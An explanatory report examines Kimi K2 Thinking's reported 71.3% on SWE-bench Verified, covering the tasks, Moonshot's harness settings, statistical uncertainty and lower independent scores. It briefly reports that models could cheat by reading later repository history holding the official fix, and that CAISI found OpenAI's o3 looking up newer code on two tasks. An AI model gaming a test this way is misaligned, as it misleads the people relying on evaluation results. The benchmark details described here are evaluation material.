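# Kimi K2 Thinking's reported 71.3% on SWE-bench Verified (November 2025)

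## What did Moonshot AI claim, and what does the score measure?

Kimi K2 Thinking is a large language model from Moonshot AI, a company based in Beijing. Moonshot released it on 6 November 2025 as an open-weights model, so anyone can download its trained parameters and run them, although the training data remain undisclosed. The two rivals Moonshot compared it with most prominently, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, are closed models, which customers can use only through their developers' products or licensed services. According to Moonshot's launch post, *Introducing Kimi K2 Thinking*, the model resolved 71.3% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models repair real bugs in open-source software. That score was within six points of the best closed model's in Moonshot's own comparison, and it matters mainly as evidence of how far open-weights models trailed closed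 ones in software engineering.

### The model

K2 Thinking has about one trillion parameters but uses only about 32 billion of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). It is a mixture-of-experts model. Nearly all of its layers contain many separate sub-networks, called experts, and a small routing component picks a few of them for each token. NVIDIA's *Kimi-K2-Thinking* (2025), a model card for the copy that NVIDIA hosts, lists 384 experts, of which the router selects eight per token, plus one shared expert. Each token therefore takes about as much computation as it would in a far smaller model, but a machine still has to hold all trillion parameters in memory.

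The Kimi K2 Thinking download is about 594 gigabytes, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2025), compared with just over a terabyte for Moonshot's earlier K2 models with the same architecture. It is smaller because it stores parameters as four-bit numbers, while the older releases used eight bits. Such coarse rounding can hurt a reasoning model's performance, so Moonshot trained this one to tolerate it. Moonshot also ran all of its reported benchmarks at four-bit precision, so the 71.3% is the score of the same compressed model that people can download.

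K2 Thinking has a context window of 256,000 tokens, which is the most text it can take into account at once. In a coding task, the window has to hold the instructions, the code the model has read, the output of its commands and its own reasoning. The model reasons between tool calls (requests to run a command, search the web or edit a file), so each result can change its next step. Moonshot said the model could make 200 to 300 tool calls in a row without human help.

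The model has a modified MIT licence, which lets anyone use it, including commercially, and copy, change or sell it, as long as they keep the copyright and licence notice with it. Moonshot added a requirement that any product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, prominently display the name "Kimi K2" in its interface.

### One task from start to finish

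SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 tasks, each pairing a real bug report, or occasionally a feature request, with the code change that resolved it. *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces* (Johnson and Helm, 2026) reproduces one of them in some detail. That task, django-11099, comes from Django, a widely used Python framework for building websites.

The task began when a user, Grosse, reported a bug to Django's maintainers in *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames*. The two pieces of code that check new usernames both used the pattern `^[\w.@+-]+$`, which should allow only letters, digits and a few symbols. In Python, however, `$` also matches just before a final line break, so a username ending in a line break would be accepted. Grosse named the file and suggested replacing `^` and `$` with the stricter markers `\A` and `\Z`.

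A model taking the test receives this text and a copy of Django's code from before the repair. It works through a harness, the program that gives it prompts and tools, runs its commands and sets its limits. Johnson and Helm describe how two unnamed agents, neither of them K2 Thinking, attempted the repair. One first looked for the file in a folder that did not exist, then found it and changed the pattern in both validators. Its first two test scripts crashed because it had not configured Django's settings. Its third script tested the pattern in isolation, and the pattern rejected a username with a trailing line break. The agent then submitted its work without running Django's own tests or deleting its three scratch files. The other agent compared the old and new patterns, made the same two-line edit, and then ran Django's authentication tests. All 494 passed.

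According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), a program grades the edited code by running two sets of unit tests, which are small automatic checks. Tests in the first set fail on the old code and must pass on the edited code. For the username bug, such a test would submit a name ending in a line break and check that the code rejects it. Tests in the second set passed before the edit and must still pass, which guards against a repair that breaks something else, such as a pattern so strict that it rejects ordinary names. The model sees neither set while it works. If any required test fails, the task counts as unresolved, with no partial credit.

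These tests can be very short. In a task that OpenAI cites as a good example, the function `kernS` in the mathematics library SymPy crashes when a user gives it the text `(2*x)/(x-1)`. The repair must pass a test that checks only whether `kernS` now turns that text into the right expression.

Because the tests check what code does, a model can pass them without reproducing the human solution. Django's maintainers adopted only part of Grosse's suggestion. They kept `^`, which behaves exactly like `\A` in this setting, and changed only the end of the pattern, so Django's code now has `^[\w.@+-]+\Z`. The two agents wrote `\A` instead of `^`, but their patches accept exactly the same usernames as the official one, so no test of which usernames are accepted could distinguish them.

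The resolve rate is the share of the 500 tasks on which a model's patch passes the task's tests. K2 Thinking's 71.3% is between 356 and 357 tasks, which isn't a whole number because Moonshot averaged five runs.

### Where the 500 tasks come from

The parent benchmark, *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang, Wettig and colleagues, 2023), collected 2,294 problems from 12 popular Python projects. The best model tested, Anthropic's Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of them. Flaws in the benchmark caused some of the failures. OpenAI gives the example of a task from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, in which a user reports that the software ignores a certain setting. The hidden test required a deprecation warning (a notice that a feature will be removed) with a precise wording. The developers had settled on that wording in a discussion the model could not see, so a competent engineer with only the bug report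 would almost certainly have failed too.

OpenAI therefore hired 93 developers with Python experience to screen 1,699 of the tasks, chosen at random. Three developers independently rated each task from 0 to 3 on how underspecified the issue was and how likely the tests were to reject a valid solution. OpenAI used the most severe of the three ratings and removed any task that scored 2 or 3 on either question or had another major defect. The developers flagged 38.3% of tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1% for unfair tests. In all, OpenAI removed 68.3% of the tasks, which left about 540. It then kept as many of the longer tasks as it could and chose the rest at random to make a set of 500, which it published with the benchmark's original makers in August 2024. GPT-4o, then an OpenAI flagship, resolved 33.2% of the new set, compared with 16% of the original benchmark.

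The filter made the tasks fairer but not more varied. All 500 are in Python, and they come from 12 projects, whose names appear in the task labels listed in *InfantAgent-Next* (2025): Django, SymPy, Sphinx, Matplotlib, scikit-learn, Astropy, xarray, pytest, Pylint, Requests, seaborn and Flask. *SWE-Proof* (2026) counts 231 tasks from Django and 75 from SymPy, so Django makes up 46% of the tasks and the two together make up 61%. A model that knew Django well would therefore score higher than its general ability warranted.

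The tasks are also small. Brand and Denain (2025) report in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, that the screeners expected an experienced engineer to need under 15 minutes for 39% of the tasks and between 15 minutes and an hour for another 52%. They expected only three tasks to take more than four hours. These estimates are guesses and may be low, since engineers who attempted four of the "under 15 minutes" tasks for the evaluator METR took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. The official solutions change an average of five lines of code in the quickest group and 14 in the next. About 87% of the tasks are bug fixes, and the benchmark does not test system design or the ability to work out what a confused customer wants.

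A score of 71.3% means that K2 Thinking, in Moonshot's harness, fixed about seven in ten short, well-described bugs in well-known Python projects. All of those projects were public long before the model existed, and Brand and Denain rate the risk of contamination (test tasks or their solutions appearing in training data) as high.

### Moonshot's coding table

Moonshot published its scores next to those of four other models. Besides GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in its thinking mode, these were K2 0905, Moonshot's own September 2025 model without extended reasoning, and DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weights model from another Chinese company. The hosting firm FriendliAI reproduces the table from Moonshot's model card, and the copy in DeepInfra's *Kimi K2 Thinking* has the same figures. The four rows closest to everyday software engineering, in per cent, are these:

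| Benchmark | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (thinking) | GPT-5 (high) | K2 Thinking | K2 0905 | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 77.2 | 74.9 | 71.3 | 69.2 | 67.8 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 68.0 | 55.3* | 61.1 | 55.9 | 57.9 |
| Multi-SWE-bench | 44.3 | 39.3* | 41.9 | 33.5 | 30.6 |
| Terminal-Bench | 51.0 | 43.8 | 47.1 | 44.5 | 37.7 |

An asterisk marks a score that Moonshot measured itself because it found no public one. Moonshot took the other GPT-5, Claude and DeepSeek figures from public sources, mainly the developers' announcements and leaderboards, so a row can mix results from different harnesses. SWE-bench Multilingual applies the same kind of test to 300 tasks from 42 projects in nine programming languages, according to SWE-bench's website. Multi-SWE-bench is a separate multilingual benchmark with a similar aim, and Terminal-Bench tests how well a model carries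 out tasks through a command line.

On SWE-bench Verified, K2 Thinking came third of the five models. It trailed GPT-5 by 3.6 points, or 18 tasks, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 5.9 points, or about 30 tasks. It led DeepSeek-V3.2 by 3.5 points.

K2 Thinking scored only 2.1 points higher than Moonshot's previous model, K2 0905, a difference of ten or eleven tasks out of 500. K2 0905, which came out two months earlier and drew much less attention, scored 69.2% without extended reasoning. The original K2 of July 2025 had scored 65.8%, according to Moonshot's technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025). If the settings behind the three figures were alike, the September update raised the score by more (3.4 points) than the move to a reasoning model did.

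K2 Thinking improved more over K2 0905 on the other three benchmarks than on SWE-bench Verified, the score that people quote. It gained 5.2 points on SWE-bench Multilingual, 8.4 on Multi-SWE-bench and 2.6 on Terminal-Bench. It also beat GPT-5 on all three, though Claude Sonnet 4.5 led on all four benchmarks. Moonshot measured two of the three GPT-5 scores itself, and a company has less reason to tune a harness for a competitor's model than for its own.

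### The claim and the headlines

In its launch message on 6 November, which TestingCatalog (2025) reproduces, Moonshot claimed state-of-the-art results on two benchmarks, but not on SWE-bench Verified. The two were Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions in more than 100 subjects, and BrowseComp, which asks for facts that are hard to find on the web. With tools, K2 Thinking scored 44.9% on the text questions of Humanity's Last Exam, where Moonshot measured 41.7% for GPT-5. On BrowseComp it scored 60.2%, compared with 54.9% for GPT-5. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored far lower on both.

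The longer launch post is less precise. It claims "new records across benchmarks that assess reasoning, coding, and agent capabilities", then lists the 71.3% directly after the two real records. K2 Thinking did not set a record on SWE-bench Verified, but a reader who skipped the table could reasonably conclude that it had. The post's own section on coding claims only "substantial gains". In the full table, K2 Thinking leads both closed models in only one of the seven coding rows, SciCode, a test of scientific programming. Its score of 44.8 there, against 44.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, is the table's only support for a coding record.

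Some headlines simplified the story further, announcing that the model outperformed proprietary ones without saying at what. Outlook Business used the phrase "Challenging GPT-5" in its headline about Kimi K2. The article itself accurately names Humanity's Last Exam, BrowseComp and Seal-0, another search test, as the tests where Moonshot claimed a win. None of the three involves fixing software. Other coverage was more careful. The programmer and blogger Willison read Moonshot's chart as showing a model ahead in reasoning and search but "not quite top" for coding, and The Decoder's caption for the same chart noted that K2 Thinking beat its closed rivals on some of the tests but not others.

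Moonshot could have made a stronger claim, since K2 Thinking beat both of the other open-weights models listed in all seven coding rows of its table. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, later ranked the models in much the same order, placing K2 Thinking below the leading American models in software engineering and ahead of earlier open-weights ones.

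## How was the 71.3% produced?

Moonshot AI ran K2 Thinking in its own adaptation of SWE-agent, a public harness from the research group behind SWE-bench. Moonshot lists most of the settings in the footnotes to its results, but does not provide the harness's code or the full prompt. The disclosed details are enough to reconstruct roughly how an attempt went and to judge how far the comparison with GPT-5 and Claude holds.

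### The agent loop

An attempt at a task is a long exchange of messages between the harness and the model. The following example, based on the Django username bug, is a reconstruction and not a record of K2 Thinking's work. The harness first sends a system prompt with general instructions, a list of the available tools and the bug report. The model replies with reasoning, followed by a tool call. Its first call would probably be a Bash command (an instruction typed at a command line) that searches Django's files for the username validators. The harness runs the command on a copy of Django's code, adds the output to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model.

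The model then reasons about the search results and calls the Edit tool to change the faulty pattern. Moonshot hasn't described its Edit tool in detail, but Anthropic has described one it built for an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model supplies a piece of existing text and a replacement, and the tool makes the change only if the existing text occurs exactly once in the file. Otherwise it returns an error message and the model can try again. In the username bug, both validators contain the same pattern, so supplying only the pattern would trigger that error. The model would have to include a neighbouring line to specify which validator to change.

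After the edit, the model can write a test script, run it and correct its work. The loop typically ends when the model replies without calling another tool. The harness then compares the edited files with the originals to produce the patch that goes to grading.

Each tool call has to follow a strict format, and models sometimes break it. For the July 2025 model, *Kimi K2* describes a component called the "enforcer", which stops the model from producing any token that would make a call invalid. Moonshot's notes on K2 Thinking don't mention the enforcer. If a company hosts K2 Thinking without something similar, the model could waste steps on malformed calls.

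### Interleaved thinking

K2 Thinking's reasoning between tool calls, known as interleaved thinking, depends on the harness. Like any language model, K2 Thinking has access to its earlier reasoning only if the harness sends that text back to it. Its replies have separate fields for reasoning and for the answer or tool calls, so a harness can easily keep the calls and drop the reasoning.

If that happened during the Django repair, the model's context would still include its search for the validators and its edit to one of them, but not its conclusion that the second validator had the same fault or its reasons for rejecting another repair. The model would have to work these out again and might reach a different answer. Moonshot AI's guide *Using Thinking Models* therefore tells developers to send back all of the earlier reasoning during multi-step tool use, although this takes up room in the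 context window and costs money.

MiniMax, another Chinese AI company, measured the effect of discarding earlier reasoning on its own model, M2. M2 scored 69.4% on SWE-bench Verified with the reasoning kept and 67.2% with it discarded, a loss of 11 tasks (MiniMax, 2025). Its score fell much more on BrowseComp, the web-search benchmark, from 44.0 to 31.4. The drop may be smaller in coding because the edited files and test results preserve much of the model's progress. These figures are only a rough guide to what K2 Thinking would lose, but a loss of two points would erase its lead over K2 0905.

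Failing to pass reasoning back to the model is also a common mistake. In a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, MiniMax blames a widely used OpenAI interface that doesn't support this, and adds that many applications drop the reasoning even where the interface allows them to return it. Moonshot presumably followed its own advice when it ran the benchmark, though it doesn't state this in its notes.

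### The disclosed settings

Moonshot AI says it "clamped" the context windows of the Bash and Edit tools, which presumably means it capped how much text each tool could return. A single test run can print thousands of lines, so a cap leaves room for the rest of the conversation, but it can also cut off the line that explains a failure. Moonshot doesn't give the size of the caps or say how much they changed the score.

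Moonshot also rewrote the system prompt "to match the task semantics", which could mean anything from a change of wording to detailed advice on how to repair bugs. Prompts can help some models more than others. OpenAI gave GPT-5 a short prompt that stressed checking solutions thoroughly, and *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) reports that the same prompt did not help o3, OpenAI's earlier reasoning model.

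The model ran at a temperature of 1.0. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each token. At 1.0 it samples from the probabilities it has calculated, instead of always taking the most likely token as it would at 0. Two runs of the same task can therefore end differently. Moonshot recommends 1.0 for K2 Thinking, so an outside tester who chose a lower value might get a worse score.

K2 Thinking ran with its full context window of 256,000 tokens, which allows longer attempts than a smaller window would. An even larger window may help only slightly. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 78.2% with a window of a million tokens, one point above its main result. K2 Thinking also ran at four-bit precision (INT4), which would, if anything, lower its score.

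Moonshot averaged five independent runs, so the result is a pass@1 score that counts every attempt rather than only the best one. Moonshot also has a "Heavy Mode", which makes eight attempts at once and merges them into one answer, but it mentions only the five separate runs in its notes on coding.

The notes give no step limit for coding tasks, though Moonshot gives one for Humanity's Last Exam (120 steps) and one for the search benchmarks (300 steps). A low limit would end some attempts before the model had finished. The claim that K2 Thinking can make 200 to 300 tool calls in a row describes what the model can do, not the number of calls in the SWE-bench runs. Moonshot illustrates it with web research, and most of the short repairs in SWE-bench would probably need far fewer calls.

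A model can cheat if its copy of a project includes later history, which contains the official fix. Moonshot AI says in *Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905*, the model card for K2 0905, that it deleted such material before each run. The notes for K2 Thinking describe the harness in almost the same words but don't mention this step. Moonshot probably still did it, since the harness seems to be the same.

Moonshot does not appear to have since published the harness, the full prompt or the run logs. For later models, it has named the program it used. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.7 Code* reports results from Kimi Code CLI, the company's command-line coding tool, but on different benchmarks, so it doesn't help anyone reproduce the 71.3%.

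### One model, three scores

Moonshot's July 2025 model shows how much the set-up can matter. *Kimi K2* gives three SWE-bench Verified scores for that one model, along with results for its rivals:

| Model | No agent loop | Agent loop, one attempt | Agent loop, several attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 (July 2025) | 51.8 | 65.8 | 71.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50.2 | 72.7* | 80.2* |
| GPT-4.1 | 40.8 | 54.6 | n/a |
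| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 36.6 | 38.8 | n/a |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 39.4 | 34.4 | n/a |

An asterisk marks a score that Moonshot copied from the developer's own report. In the first column, the model wrote a single patch and could not run tests. Giving Kimi K2 Bash and Edit tools and letting it react to the results added 14 points, or 70 tasks.

For the last column, Moonshot used best-of-N selection. The model made several attempts at each task, an internal verifier picked one of the patches, and only that patch was graded. This is stricter than counting a task as solved if any attempt passes, because the verifier can pick a bad patch when a good one is available. Best-of-N selection still added 5.8 points. Moonshot doesn't give the number of attempts or explain how the verifier worked.

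The July figure comparable to K2 Thinking's 71.3% is 65.8%. The 71.6% was produced by a different method, so comparing it with the 71.3% would wrongly suggest that Moonshot made no progress between July and November.

The gain from an agent loop also varies widely between models. Qwen3, an open-weights model from Alibaba, did worse with the loop than without it. Kimi K2 was slightly ahead of Claude Sonnet 4 without a loop and 6.9 points behind with one, although Anthropic produced Claude's score with the loop in its own harness. Moonshot's harness may suit its own models too. On Terminal-Bench, the July model scored 30% in Moonshot's in-house framework and 25% in the benchmark's default one.

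### Were the rivals' scores comparable?

Moonshot took the GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores from their developers' announcements, so each model ran in a set-up that its own developer had chosen:

| | K2 Thinking | GPT-5 (high) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported score | 71.3% | 74.9% | 77.2% |
| Tasks | presumably all 500 | 477 | 500 |
| Runs averaged | 5 | not stated | 10 |
| Tools | Bash and Edit | not stated | Bash and a text-replacement editor |
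| Prompt | rewritten, unpublished | stressed thorough checking | urged over 100 tool uses and writing tests first |

This is a reasonable way to compare what each company could get out of its own model, but it doesn't separate the effect of the models from that of the harnesses and prompts. The Claude figure is at least an average of single attempts, like Moonshot's. Moonshot rightly left out of its table Anthropic's other figure, 82.0%, which came from a method that made several attempts in parallel, discarded patches that broke the project's existing tests and used a scoring model to choose among the rest.

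The GPT-5 score has a different problem. OpenAI omitted 23 of the 500 tasks because their solutions did not run reliably on its computers. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes such omissions as fairly common, and Epoch leaves out 16 tasks. But OpenAI's 23 were not a random selection, since seven came from Matplotlib and only two from Django, which supplies nearly half of the benchmark.

GPT-5 solved 74.9% of 477 tasks, or about 357. If it had failed the other 23 tasks in the full set of 500, it would have scored about 71%, level with K2 Thinking. If it had solved all 23, it would have scored 76%.

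A more complete GPT-5 score was already available when Moonshot published its table. In September, OpenAI said in *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025) that it had fixed the problem and now reported results on all 500 tasks. Neowin's *OpenAI releases GPT‑5-Codex, a new GPT-5 model optimized for agentic coding* put GPT-5's new score at 72.8%, or 364 tasks. If nothing else had changed, GPT-5 would have solved only about seven of the missing 23. With the new score, GPT-5's lead over K2 Thinking would be 1.5 points instead of 3.6, so Moonshot made its own model look worse by quoting the older number. However, the table omits GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 tuned for programming, which scored 74.5% in the same OpenAI announcement.

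### How much of the gap could be chance?

The 500 tasks are a sample of the bugs the benchmark could have included, and a different 500 would have given a different score. For a random sample, the standard error (the typical size of the error due to sampling) is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the score and n is the number of tasks. For K2 Thinking, that is √(0.713 × 0.287/500), or about 2.0 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 67% to 75%. The true uncertainty is probably larger because the many Django tasks are not independent.

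Averaging five runs barely reduces the total standard error, because all five use the same tasks. It reduces only the variation between runs, which is small. Moonshot AI reports K2 0905's score as 69.2 ± 0.63, where 0.63 points (about three tasks) is the standard deviation across five full runs. The standard deviation is this low because the model solves most tasks either nearly every time or almost never. The variation would be the same if the model solved about 40 tasks half the time and the other 460 had fixed outcomes. If K2 Thinking was equally consistent, averaging five runs cut the run-to-run error from 0.63 points to 0.28, but the total standard error only from 2.02 to 1.94.

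Which of these errors matters depends on the question. If the two set-ups were alike, K2 Thinking is very likely better than K2 0905 on these 500 tasks, because its 2.1-point lead is about five times the run-to-run error in the difference. It is much less certain that K2 Thinking would also do better on 500 new tasks.

A first estimate treats K2 Thinking's score and each closed model's score as if they came from separate samples of tasks, which gives a standard error of about 2.8 points for the gap between them. Claude's lead of 5.9 points is just over two standard errors, the usual threshold for ruling out chance. GPT-5's lead of 3.6 points is well below that threshold, and a lead of 1.5 points would be about half a standard error.

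That estimate is too crude, though, because the models attempted mostly the same tasks. A paired comparison accounts for this by counting only the tasks that one model solved and the other failed. Suppose that GPT-5 solved 18 more of the 500 tasks than K2 Thinking did, which is a 3.6-point lead. If it solved 28 tasks that K2 Thinking failed, and failed 10 that K2 Thinking solved, the standard error of the gap would be 1.2 points, and the lead would be too large to attribute to chance. If those counts were 68 and 50 instead, the standard error would be 2.2 points, and chance could easily explain the lead.

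Both cases give the same two headline scores. Telling them apart would require a list of the tasks each model solved in each run, but Moonshot published only the average.

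## Did independent testers get the same result?

Independent testers got lower scores than Moonshot's reported 71.3%. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, measured 56.2% for K2 Thinking, and Vals AI, a company that compares AI models, measured 60.2%. Neither test was a replication, because neither ran the model in Moonshot's harness with Moonshot's prompt and settings. No outside group appears to have published a replication, and nobody could do an exact one without the harness code and the full prompt.

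CAISI and Vals AI independently tested the model on essentially the same tasks in a different harness. A lower score in another harness suggests how much of the 71.3% depends on Moonshot's setup, but it doesn't prove that Moonshot's figure was wrong.

### CAISI's measurement

CAISI tested K2 Thinking in November 2025 and published the results in December. K2 Thinking scored 56.2% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 63.0% for GPT-5 and 66.7% for Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model older than Sonnet 4.5. Among other open-weights models, DeepSeek V3.1 scored 54.8% and OpenAI's gpt-oss scored 42.6%. K2 Thinking's lead over DeepSeek V3.1 was 1.4 points, or about seven tasks, which could easily be chance.

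CAISI refers readers to its September 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek's models for details of its method. Its later evaluations probably used a similar design. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro with ReAct, the standard agent in the public testing framework Inspect. ReAct runs a simple loop of reasoning and tool calls. CAISI limited each SWE-bench attempt to 500,000 "weighted tokens".

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) defines that unit as the sum of all output tokens, 23% of new input tokens and 2% of all input tokens. The 2% weight is small because each step resends the whole conversation, so the same text counts many times.

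K2 Thinking used an average of 1.9 million tokens per task in Vals AI's test. If 50,000 of those were output and 100,000 were new input, the weighted total would be 50,000 + 23,000 + 37,000 = 110,000, less than a quarter of the budget. If CAISI applied that budget in 2025, it probably cut off only unusually long attempts.

The models CAISI tested in 2025 could also reach the internet, so they could have cheated. CAISI searched its logs for this, covering 498 tasks with one attempt per model, but did not include K2 Thinking. It found that OpenAI's o3 had looked up newer versions of the code on two tasks. It found no successful cheating of this kind by GPT-5 or Opus 4, so copied solutions probably don't explain their lead over K2 Thinking.

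CAISI says its SWE-bench scores tend to be lower than other testers' and names the system prompt, the harness and the token budget as likely causes. Its 56.2% for K2 Thinking is therefore more useful for comparing the model with others CAISI tested than for estimating the best score the model can reach.

### Vals AI and the bash-only test

Vals AI used mini-SWE-agent, a minimal public harness from the makers of SWE-bench. The first version, from July 2025, had about 100 lines of Python, according to SWE-bench. The model's only tool is Bash, so it has to search, edit and test by typing commands. Each command runs independently, according to the harness's documentation, so if the model changes folders in one command, the next command still starts in the original folder.

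These conditions make some simple edits awkward. To fix Django's username pattern using only Bash, a model might write a short Python script or a search-and-replace command, in which `^`, `$`, `.` and `\` can all have special meanings. A model that has practised mainly with an editing tool could lose time or make mistakes on such edits.

Vals AI ran each model with its provider's default settings, apart from raising the limit on output length to the maximum. Its results for K2 Thinking and the two main rivals in Moonshot's table were these:

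| | K2 Thinking | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (thinking) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolve rate | 60.2% | 69.0% | 70.0% |
| Cost per task | $0.37 | $0.27 | $0.81 |
| Tokens per task | 1.91 million | 0.58 million | 1.36 million |
| Time per task | 27 min 12 s | 3 min 53 s | 6 min 1 s |

K2 Thinking cost less than Claude. It cost more than GPT-5 because it used more than three times as many tokens. Dividing cost by resolve rate gives about $0.61 per solved task for K2 Thinking, $0.39 for GPT-5 and $1.16 for Claude.

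Three more closed models came out later in November 2025. At Vals AI, GPT-5.1 scored 69.8%, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 both scored 76.4%. The OpenAI model closest in score to K2 Thinking was the small GPT-5 Mini, at 60.8%.

Vals AI also breaks the scores down by how long the human screeners thought a task would take an engineer:

| Estimated time | Tasks | K2 Thinking | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
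|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 194 | 78% | 84% | 83% |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 261 | 54% | 65% | 67% |
| 1 to 4 hours | 42 | 19% | 26% | 31% |
| Over 4 hours | 3 | 33% | 33% | 0% |

GPT-5 solved 44 more tasks than K2 Thinking, about 29 of them in the 15-minute-to-one-hour group. K2 Thinking also trailed on the quickest repairs, not just on longer tasks. The last row covers only three tasks, too few to tell us much about any of the models.

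SWE-bench runs an official "bash-only" leaderboard with the same harness, but scores depend on the harness version. In 1.x releases, the harness extracts commands from the model's ordinary text and sets the temperature to 0 where the model allows it. In 2.x releases, the model makes tool calls and the harness does not set the temperature. SWE-bench warns that results from 1.x and 2.x are not necessarily comparable. The 1.x releases suit K2 Thinking poorly because Moonshot trained it to make tool calls and recommends a temperature of 1.0.

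The leaderboard's maintainers ran a new round of tests in February 2026. *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (Willison, 2026) lists the ten best models, with Claude Opus 4.5 first at 76.8%. Kimi K2.5, Moonshot's next model, made the top ten, but K2 Thinking did not. Its absence is weak evidence against K2 Thinking, because the round focused on the newest models and may not have included it.

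### The gaps grew too

If outside harnesses were simply harder for everyone, all the scores would fall by about the same amount and the gaps would stay put. Instead, K2 Thinking fell further than the closed models:

| | K2 Thinking | GPT-5 | GPT-5's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's table | 71.3 | 74.9 | 3.6 |
| CAISI | 56.2 | 63.0 | 6.8 |
| Vals AI | 60.2 | 69.0 | 8.8 |

K2 Thinking scored 15.1 points below its reported 71.3% in CAISI's test and 11.1 points below it in Vals AI's. GPT-5 scored 11.9 and 5.9 points below its originally reported score, or 9.8 and 3.8 points below OpenAI's corrected score of 72.8%. Using the corrected score, GPT-5's reported lead over K2 Thinking was 1.5 points, and it grew to 6.8 in CAISI's test and 8.8 in Vals AI's. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 7.2 points below its reported score in Vals AI's test, and its lead over K2 Thinking grew from 5.9 points to 9.8.

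Chance probably doesn't explain the change at Vals AI. The testers used nearly the same tasks, so an unlucky selection can't account for it, and repeated runs of K2 0905 typically varied by less than a point.

Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* reports that CAISI had already found developers' own software-engineering scores optimistic in its September 2025 evaluation. CAISI attributed the differences to agent set-ups, token budgets, available tools, randomness and variations in the dataset. These causes could all apply to K2 Thinking, but the list doesn't show which did.

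### Newer tasks

CAISI and Vals AI both used the old public tasks, so neither could rule out contamination. SWE-rebench (2026) reduces that risk by collecting new GitHub problems every month, and it runs all the main models in one harness. K2 Thinking was released before the January and February 2026 problems appeared, so its training data can't have contained them.

Each model makes five attempts at each problem. The main score is pass@1, but SWE-rebench also reports pass@5, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in five tries. The January scores in this table for models other than the two Kimi models come from Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-rebench January 2026 (test)* (2026), a page on a site that collects benchmark results:

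| Pass@1 | January (48 tasks) | February (57 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52.9 | 65.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47.1 | 60.0 |
| K2 Thinking | 43.8 | 57.4 |
| GLM-5 | 42.1 | 62.8 |
| GLM-4.7 | 41.3 | 58.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 37.9 | 58.5 |

In January, K2 Thinking scored 43.8% pass@1, the highest of any open-weights model and the same as Claude Opus 4.5. In February, it ranked ninth among open-weights models, behind several others including its successor, K2.5, and GLM-5 and GLM-4.7 from the Chinese company Z.ai.

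The samples are too small for these rankings to mean much. K2 Thinking trailed Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 3.3 points in January and 2.6 in February, or about one and a half tasks each time. SWE-rebench gives K2 Thinking's February score a standard error of 2.8 points, but this appears to cover only variation between runs. With 57 tasks, the choice of tasks adds an error of up to 6.5 points. A 95% interval using that larger error is about 45% to 70%.

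The 43.8% also doesn't show that contamination inflated the 71.3%, because the tasks are different and may be harder. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained 12.9 points between January and February without any change to the model, and K2 Thinking gained 13.6. Part of the increase may have come from changes SWE-rebench made in February, when it removed an 80-step limit and began describing the functions that some hidden tests call.

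K2 Thinking's results in February were unusually inconsistent, with the largest standard error of the 34 models and coding tools with scores. It solved 71.9% of the problems at least once in five attempts (pass@5), slightly more than Claude Sonnet 4.5's 69.6%, but it solved them less reliably. It also used more tokens per problem than Claude (3.4 million compared with 2.4 million), and its context window was half the size of the one Moonshot used.

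K2 Thinking compared better with GLM-4.7 and K2.5 in these results than in Vals AI's. Across the two months, weighted by the number of tasks, K2 Thinking and GLM-4.7 each averaged about 51%, and K2.5 averaged about 49%. At Vals AI, GLM-4.7 scored 69.4% and K2.5 scored 70.0%, which put K2 Thinking nine or ten points behind both. Something about Vals AI's run may have lowered K2 Thinking's score, or the two newer models' training may have suited the old benchmark particularly well. The disagreement could also be partly chance, since there were only 105 new tasks.

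### Why did K2 Thinking lose more than its rivals?

The effect of the harness has the best evidence behind it. Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-Bench Verified (SWE-Agent Metrics)* (2026) lists February 2026 scores for seven models in up to three harnesses. The figures probably come from Alibaba's report on Qwen3-Coder-Next, one of the models listed. K2 Thinking isn't among them, but the comparison includes SWE-agent, which Moonshot adapted for its own test, and mini-SWE-agent, which Vals AI used:

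| Model | SWE-agent | mini-SWE-agent | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.2 | 77.8 | 79.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.0 | 68.4 | 74.6 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 74.8 | 70.4 | 71.0 |
| GLM-4.7 | 74.2 | 70.4 | 70.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 73.2 | 70.8 | n/a |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 70.6 | 71.1 | 71.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 70.2 | 67.2 | 72.6 |

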